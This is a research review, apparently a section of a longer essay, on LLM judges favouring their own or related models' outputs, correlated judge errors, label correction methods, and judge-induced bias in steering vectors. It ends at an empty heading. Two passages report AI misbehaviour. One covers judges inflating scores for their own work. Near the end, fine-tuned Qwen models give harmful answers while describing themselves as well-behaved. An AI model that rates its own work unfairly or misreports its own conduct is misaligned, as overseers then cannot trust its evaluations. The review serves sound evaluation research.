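The best-known early evidence that judges favour their own text comes from *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each judged pairs of unlabelled news summaries, one written by the judge itself and the other by a person or another model. In one task the judge had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written. All three judges favoured their own summaries most strongly when the other summary was by a person, and these were also the pairs in which they could most easily identify their own.

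The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own summaries. The models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with recognition, which the researchers took as evidence that recognition causes preference. They also labelled each summary with the other's author. This reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two collections of articles.

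Self-preference may not require recognition, however. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges reward text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. A model writes by choosing probable tokens, so its own answers are usually more predictable to it than other models' answers are. The standard measure of this is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

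An answer's perplexity is 2 if the judge gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if each probability is one quarter.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges, three of which had negative gaps. They also compared verdicts with perplexity for six open models. Most tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. These results fit the likelihood account, but they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so this test left out the judge with the largest bias.

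### Better answers and harder questions

A judge may also vote for its own answer because that answer is better. In the GPT-4 comparisons above, people preferred GPT-4's answer 88% of the time. When one side wins that often, some of its losses are probably cases where the person voting picked the worse answer. If GPT-4 votes for its own answer in those cases, it looks biased even though it chose the better one.

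Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers a program can check. They counted only cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the other model's. On programming problems, 11 judges still preferred their own answer in 40% to 68% of these cases, averaged over seven opponents. A judge choosing at random would do so 50% of the time. The judges may well have been guessing, since they had got these problems wrong themselves.

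Roytburg and colleagues designed a baseline to separate guessing from self-preference. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference answer that is right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. They then replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability again. Self-preference is the average difference:

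P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, they use answers that other models rated as worse than the reference. The table gives their results for five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Questions it got wrong | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
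|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

In most of the cases that looked like self-preference, the judge also voted for other models' wrong answers. The remaining self-preference increases with the judge's size, although larger judges have fewer wrong answers of their own to favour.

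Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Each test covered one judge on one dataset, and 51% of the tests remained statistically significant.

The 2024 finding on news summaries was among those that did not hold up. On one collection, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 47% of the time, but for other models' worse summaries 70% of the time. This reversal is uncertain because it rests on 104 summaries and on GPT-5's judgment of which ones were worse. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4 as a related model, it would have rejected only GPT-4's poorest summaries, and GPT-4's votes against those would have been justified.

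Two wrong answers can also be wrong to different degrees, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent. The baseline is therefore a good test of whether authorship matters. But for a developer who lets Qwen 2.5 72B grade its own work, the full 62% still matters, because every one of those votes rewards a wrong answer.

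### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline of how often the judge twice chose a preselected answer when both answers came from other models.

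Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers. It chose them twice in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them twice in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

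Greater capability did not remove the bias. The size of the bias showed no clear correlation with the quality of a model's own answers. Of the thirteen models that could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

The pairs were only roughly equal, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the permitted margin. The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, also can't remove a judge's general taste in style, although they say it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the preselected one, so a taste for numbered lists helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other. The baseline does correct for inconsistency. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, chose its own answer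 twice in 0.7% of pairs and had a baseline of 0.7%. Its bias of zero isn't evidence of fairness, because its verdict almost always changed with the order.

A judge that prefers lists and writes lists will seem to favour itself, even if it favours other models' lists just as much. Similarly, Claude's −23 points could mean that it votes for its own answers less often than other judges do, or that most judges would have voted the same way. Distinguishing between these explanations requires showing the same answers to other judges.

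### One answer, eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with medical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. All eight then scored and ranked the answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

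average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author's own model.

First place is rank 1, so a positive result means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cancels out.

| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answers | Its score for them minus outside judges' score (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
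|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher even though it gave them lower scores than outside judges did, so it must have marked the other models' answers down even more. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers near the top, so counting wins would miss their bias.

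Claude Opus 5's bias is harder to assess. Outside judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could rank them at most about one place higher. It ranked them 0.97 places higher, which is close to that limit, and a test with stronger rivals might reveal a larger bias.

A model that ranks its own answer higher than the others do could sometimes be right, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions. Even without that comparison, some of the eight judges must be overrating their own answers, because they gave them an average rank of about 3.4, while the ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5.

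Showing judges the models' names barely changed the preference, which fell from 1.24 places to 1.15 on 200 of the questions. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, swapping the labels reversed the preference. This may be because false labels conflict with what a judge already responds to in the text, while correct labels add little to it. The preference also remained, at 1.26 places, when the researchers removed the five scoring criteria on a sample of 100 questions. It was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, in simulated consultations with patients.

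### Criteria that a program can check

Medical answers leave room for taste, but self-preference also appears where there is none. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether answers met criteria that a program could verify. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and others were tests that a piece of code had to pass. The researchers took the answers that failed and calculated

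rate at which the judge passes its own failures ÷ rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two of the ratios were statistically significant. The ratios for code varied much more. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had 6.0, and two Claude 4.5 models had 1.7 and 1.8. Qwen 3 235B, at 0.83, showed no self-preference.

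GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but its verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, the best result of the 12. Since it can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, it must have passed at most 5% of those by unrelated models, and the ratio is large partly because that rate is so low.

Strong models also tend to fail only the hardest tests, where any judge is more likely to make a mistake. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, although it fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its bias.

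A judge could produce these results without a preference for its own code, because it may miss the same bug when checking a program as it did when writing it. Hiding the author's name would not prevent that.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges and adjusted for how lenient the judge was in general. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick scored itself slightly too low. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, as one would expect if judgement calls leave more room for it.

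### Better work by people

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standard as human employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six recent models met this standard, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

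This is evidence that self-preference persists in the strongest public models, and on realistic tasks. The model's own answer was not the better one, at least by Epoch's standards. But the models were comparing their own work with a person's, so they might prefer any AI-written report to a human one. They might also be unable to recognise what makes the human work better, just as they were unable to produce it. One could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' baseline to this case by having each model compare the human work with another model's attempt.

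### Relatives of the judge

If a judge favours its own text because of style or shared mistakes, it should also favour text by closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this without having any judge score its own output. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

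The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won. If the judge changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed, each answer counted as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
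| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference is 6.7 points. Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge removes the effect of answer strength, for the same reason that the double comparison of Red and Blue did in the earlier example. The more obvious method, comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes bias with answer strength. It makes Qwen appear biased by 16 points and Yi almost fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and the method's results correlate with answer strength at 0.95.

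Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts on some of the pairs. The family preference was just as large after accounting for these verdicts, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. The 6.7-point estimate may be too low, because the judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and counting these pairs as ties hides any preference in them. The difference was 21 points among consistent verdicts alone, but these over-represent the judges that reversed less often, so that figure isn't a fair estimate either.

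Other evidence that judges favour their own family is weaker. Garg's judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. On HealthBench, the two larger Gemma judges gave Gemma 3 4B 3 to 4 extra points, while the Llama judges did not strongly favour Llama models.

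### Does familiarity explain it?

Awuni and colleagues found that judges typically gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own model family and about 0.25 in answers from other families. Judges therefore predict text from their own family much better than text from other families, as the likelihood account requires.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the votes that controlled for the quality, style and length of the answers. In this model, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher if it came from a model in the judge's family. When they also controlled for the probability the judge assigned to the answer, the figure fell to about 12%. The underlying coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

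This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of model can change for technical reasons when one adds a variable. Training could also make models both more likely to produce a style and more likely to rate it highly. For example, a developer might train a family of models on answers that begin with a short summary. The models would then assign higher probability to such summaries, and they might also have learned to rate answers with them more highly. Perplexity and votes would be correlated without either causing the other. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

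Pombal and colleagues found less support for the likelihood account. In their data, self-preference was related more to the length of the answers and to how well a judge could recognise its own answers than to perplexity. The results may differ because their judges checked one criterion at a time, whereas Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the better answer overall, which gives a familiar style more chance to influence the verdict.

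If familiarity does play a part, post-training is a likely source, since G. and Lindsey traced assistants' extra confidence on their own text to that stage. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied judging directly in *Beyond the Surface*. They found that a judge's self-preference depends on both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data, and that changing either can reduce it.

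## Whether several judges or human labels can correct the bias

If judges favour themselves and their relatives, an obvious remedy is to average the scores of several judges from different families. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose k judges score a text, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

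Adding judges shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | 8 judges amount to | 100 judges amount to | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
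| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If each judge is typically off by one point, the average of eight independent judges is off by about 0.35 points. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the average is off by about 0.69 points.

The formula covers only errors that vary from text to text. If all eight judges score every story one point too high, the average is also one point too high, and the correlation between their errors won't reveal it.

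### How often judges make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an estimated 94% for nine independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

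Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Two judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. About half of the mistakes that all nine judges made came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The judges may have used a looser definition of contradiction than the human annotators, and adding more judges with the same definition would not have changed the result.

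A panel can still help. *SynthAVE* found that 21 judge configurations checking product labels for online shops amounted to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any one of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Identifying the best model, though, requires a set of correct answers.

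Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 41% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49.

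Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The pattern extended beyond model families, with every judge giving higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

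As with self-preference, the judge may simply be accepting mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

They then compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. If this continues, replacing a panel's judges with more accurate ones will make the panel less independent.

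Some of this similarity may just reflect hard questions. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, applied Goel and colleagues' measure to 27,842 test items and found a median similarity of 0.50. After he adjusted for each item's difficulty, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was about zero. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but found that it would account for only 0.06 of the 0.39 correlation.

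The two probably differ because they define difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. Zinner's statistical method infers it from the models' own results, so a question that people find easy but that misleads every model counts as hard. Adjusting for difficulty measured this way can hide errors that shared training causes. Averaging cannot remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

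### Eight reviewers for a conference paper

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far, in which up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human reviewer's did, but eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. If we treat the human reviewers' errors as independent, the formula above gives a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. The eight models' combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

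Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also had nine AI systems decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both made the judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

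Human reviewers are an unreliable standard, though. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) looked at 36,464 submissions to one conference and found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Some of a model's measured error is therefore noise in the human scores. But if that noise is independent, it can't explain why the models' errors are two to four times as correlated as the reviewers' errors, because both groups are compared with human scores.

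Pooling works better for collecting problems than for averaging scores. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. When problems are collected, only one judge has to find an error, whereas in a vote the other judges could overrule that judge. Someone still has to check the findings, and Litvak did not count false alarms.

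### Judges that differ in their standards

These results suggest choosing judges that are as different as possible, but judges can also differ in the standards they apply. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. The most generous gave an average of 8.43 and the strictest 3.95. Three of them rated at least 96% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the strictest rated only 7% that high.

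A panel's average score depends on who is on it. The typical paper gets 6.2 from a panel of the most generous reviewer and the strictest, but about 8 if another generous reviewer replaces the strictest. Subtracting each reviewer's average score can remove this part of the judge effect, but the reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better. The correlation between two reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

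A low correlation could mean that the reviewers make independent errors, in which case averaging their scores is right. It could also mean that one rewards originality and another rewards careful experiments, in which case the average reflects a compromise that nobody chose. In Cao and colleagues' study, the judges mostly agreed about individual qualities but weighted them differently, which suggests that the second case is common.

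A developer wants judges that share a standard but make different mistakes, which is hard to achieve. Training judges on the same examples of good and bad answers would make their standards more alike, but would probably also give them the same blind spots. The developer can't tell a shared standard from a shared mistake from scores alone, which is a reason to collect human labels.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

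People don't have to label everything. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large number of answers and people label a small random sample that the judge has labelled too. Then

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

Human labels on a small sample can correct a judge's average score. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 500, it passes 78% and people pass 70%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 72%. This works whether the extra points come from self-preference, leniency or a bias toward long answers. But a judge can favour one model over another, so the sample has to include answers from every model being scored. The correction also applies only to the average and leaves the 10,000 individual labels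 as biased as before.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that, without a correction, a worse model can score higher than a better one. Suppose a judge gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A model that makes only five of those mistakes, and no others, disagrees with the judge on five questions and scores 95%. A perfect model disagrees on all ten and scores 90%. Among models whose only mistakes are ones the judge also makes, more accurate models get lower scores.

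They then worked out how many human labels a judge can save. If ρ is now the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, then n human labels plus any number of judge labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. They proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the human labels, however many answers it marks.

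Even an accurate judge can help only a little. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge is correct 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of the answers it rejects are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true ones, ρ², is 0.39, so 500 human labels combined with the judge are worth at most 820 labels without it.

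The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each answer either passes or fails, and the human labels are correct.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is right on average, and it doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will go wrong.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

The last assumption matters most, and it fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge assesses a weak model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises from two to four. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helps a little, but Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference then has a similar limit of two. In their experiments with verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models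 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is a problem for subjective qualities. If the people who label stories for warmth disagree, the method corrects the judge towards their average view. This makes it clear whose standard the score reflects, but another group could give a different correction.

### Letting the judges weight one another

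Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, avoid human labels altogether. They give a group of models a written list of values, called a constitution, and have each model judge which of two answers fits it better. The judges don't know who wrote the answers. From these comparisons, the researchers estimate T_ij, the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of the group. Each model's score t_j then satisfies

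t_j = Σ t_i T_ij,

where the sum is over all the judges i. A judge's opinion therefore counts for more if the model itself has a high score. The equation looks circular, but it has exactly one solution once the scores have to add up to 1. One can find it by starting with equal weights and recalculating until they stop changing.

The weighting is based on the assumption that models that follow the constitution better are also better at judging whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues note that this probably holds for kindness but may not for plain speaking.

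The risk is that judges with the same preferences will give each other more weight. In a made-up example, models A and B were post-trained in similar ways, and C was not.

| Judge | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| **Plain average** | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| **EigenBench score** | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The weighting lowers C's score from 27% to 20%. That is an improvement if C is unkind and favours itself. But the table would be the same if C were the kindest and A and B both mistook flattery for kindness, and then the weighting would make the result worse. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the general point that, unless reviewers' errors are independent, their choices alone are equally consistent with the reviewers always being right and with their always being wrong.

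Chang and colleagues tested the method on science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. The method may not work as well for judging kindness. Models that know more science can agree because they have the right answers, but models may agree about kindness only because their developers trained them towards the same manner.

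The researchers also asked people to compare answers for kindness. On average, a person and a model differed about as much in their ratings as two people did. The models' shared idea of kindness therefore probably doesn't differ wildly from people's, but this test could miss a shared bias that is small compared with the disagreement between people.

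## Using one model's labels and explanations to interpret another

To find a trait in a model's activations, researchers need examples of text with and without the trait. They often have a second model sort the examples:

1. The subject model writes many replies.
2. A judge model labels each reply for the trait.
3. The researchers record the subject's activations for the replies.
4. They subtract one group's average activation from the other's to get a probe or a steering vector.

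The resulting direction is in the subject model's own coordinates, but the judge model's standard affects it by determining which replies go into which average.

### How a second property gets into the direction

Suppose the trait is sycophancy, and the subject's activation for a reply is

h = a × u + w × v + other differences,

where a is how far the reply gives in to a user's false belief, w is how warm it is, and u and v are the directions for these two properties. If the other differences average out, then

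average of flagged replies − average of unflagged replies = Δa × u + Δw × v,

where Δa and Δw are the differences between the groups' average values of a and w. The result is a pure sycophancy direction only if the flagged replies are no warmer on average than the others. A judge that is partly responding to warmth will make them warmer.

In a made-up example, the subject writes six kinds of reply equally often. The first number in each activation is 3 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if the reply corrects it. The second number is the reply's warmth. The judge flags every agreeing reply as sycophantic, but it also wrongly flags effusive corrections.

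| Reply | Activation | Sycophantic? | Flagged by the judge? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, cool | (3, 0) | yes | yes | 6.75 |
| Agrees, friendly | (3, 1) | yes | yes | 7.5 |
| Agrees, effusive | (3, 2) | yes | yes | 8.25 |
| Corrects, cool | (0, 0) | no | no | 0 |
| Corrects, friendly | (0, 1) | no | no | 0.75 |
| Corrects, effusive | (0, 2) | no | yes | 1.5 |

The flagged replies average (2.25, 1.25) and the others average (0, 0.5), so the direction is (2.25, 0.75). Correct labels would have given (3, 0). Steering with the faulty direction adds one unit of warmth for every three units of agreement.

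With a cut-off of 1, the faulty probe matches the judge's label on every reply, including new replies of the same six kinds, but it is right about sycophancy only 83% of the time. A correct probe, which ignores warmth, would match the judge's labels only 83% of the time. Testing against the same judge therefore hides the fault and makes the better probe look worse. Using the judge to score the steered replies has the same problem, because the judge counts some of the added warmth as sycophancy.

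*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the output was evil. The judge wrongly flagged text with words such as "cold" or "sad", so the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. Garg found that a judge's character changes its scores for identical stories, which suggests that differently tuned judges could also produce different directions for the same trait.

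A perfect judge doesn't solve the problem if the replies are unbalanced. Suppose the subject never writes cool agreement or effusive corrections. Correct labels then give averages of (3, 1.5) and (0, 0.5). The difference is (3, 1), the same faulty direction as before.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it. When the sentences were contradictory, the models' correct answers were nearly always "contradiction" and their wrong answers nearly always "entailment". A vector computed from these correct and wrong answers therefore largely captures a preference for one answer over the other. Steering with it can fix the wrong answers without improving the models' reasoning.

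### How well researchers have validated the labels

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from OLMo 3 7B at many points in its pre-training. Even very early vectors could steer the finished assistant. For evil, the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then had the model continue phrases such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that were incoherent or didn't express the intended character. To get the evil vector, they took the average activation for the malicious Alex and subtracted the average for the kind one.

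In this method, the descriptions define the two groups and the judge only filters them, so the judge's standard has less influence than in the sycophancy example. But the descriptions can introduce other properties. For example, the malicious Alex is also cold and calculating, so the vector may partly represent coldness.

To validate the judge, two people compared pairs of continuations, and each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91% of them. But in every pair, the judge had scored one continuation below 20 and the other above 70. The filter's cut-off was 50, so the test left out scores near the cut-off, where a different standard would be most likely to change whether a continuation passed.

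The faulty sycophancy judge would do almost as well on such a test. Pairing each kind of reply it flags with each kind it doesn't gives eight pairs, and in six of them the flagged reply is more sycophantic. If people chose correctly in those six and at random in the other two, they would agree with the judge 87.5% of the time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues warn that their judge may have systematic preferences about how a trait should be expressed.

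The researchers also repeated the extraction with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For all four traits, the two judges' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 or more. For the evil trait, the researchers tried three ways of presenting Alex.

| How the prompt presented Alex | Pairs that passed GPT-4.1-mini's filter | Similarity of the two judges' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 0.994 |
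| Story | 28% | 0.983 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 0.928 |

Vectors from different formats had similarities below 0.5, so the format mattered far more than the judge. Steering with vectors from different formats also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. For example, sadism became very rare with the dialogue vector.

The similarity between the two judges' vectors is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. When most continuations pass the filter, two judges will keep mostly the same ones, so their vectors can hardly differ. The similarity was lowest for dialogue, where the filter removed the most, although three formats are too few to establish a pattern. A similarity of 0.93 is also an angle of about 22 degrees, which is enough for a vector to contain a second component 40% as long as the shared one. For comparison, the faulty sycophancy direction has a similarity of 0.95 to the correct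 one.

The judge may matter more when it scores the steered text. The dialogue vector had the weakest average effect of the three formats with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but the strongest with DeepSeek. Scores varied widely from one answer to the next, and each judge had also filtered the examples for the vectors it scored, so the judges' scoring may not be the only cause of the reversal.

As a control, the researchers steered with random directions and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls, which rules out that any vector of that size would work as well. But a vector that partly represented coldness would pass the same test.

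### When two labels for one trait disagree

A direction also depends on what the labels measure. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. This made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. The researchers then measured misalignment by having GPT-4o mini rate the models' answers and by asking the models about themselves.

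The two measures agreed for some models but not others. For 97% of the questions, the model trained on bad security advice gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. But when it had to choose which of two descriptions fitted it better, it always picked the description of a well-behaved AI.

In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment in every model. A developer who used a model's self-descriptions as labels could therefore get a probe that barely detects harmful answers. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the researchers recorded the two sets of activations during different tasks.

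The probes also worked well on the other fine-tuned models. These all started from the same Qwen model, so they should share most of their coordinates, much as the versions of OLMo 2 did when Laubrock swapped their layers.

### Models that describe activations in words

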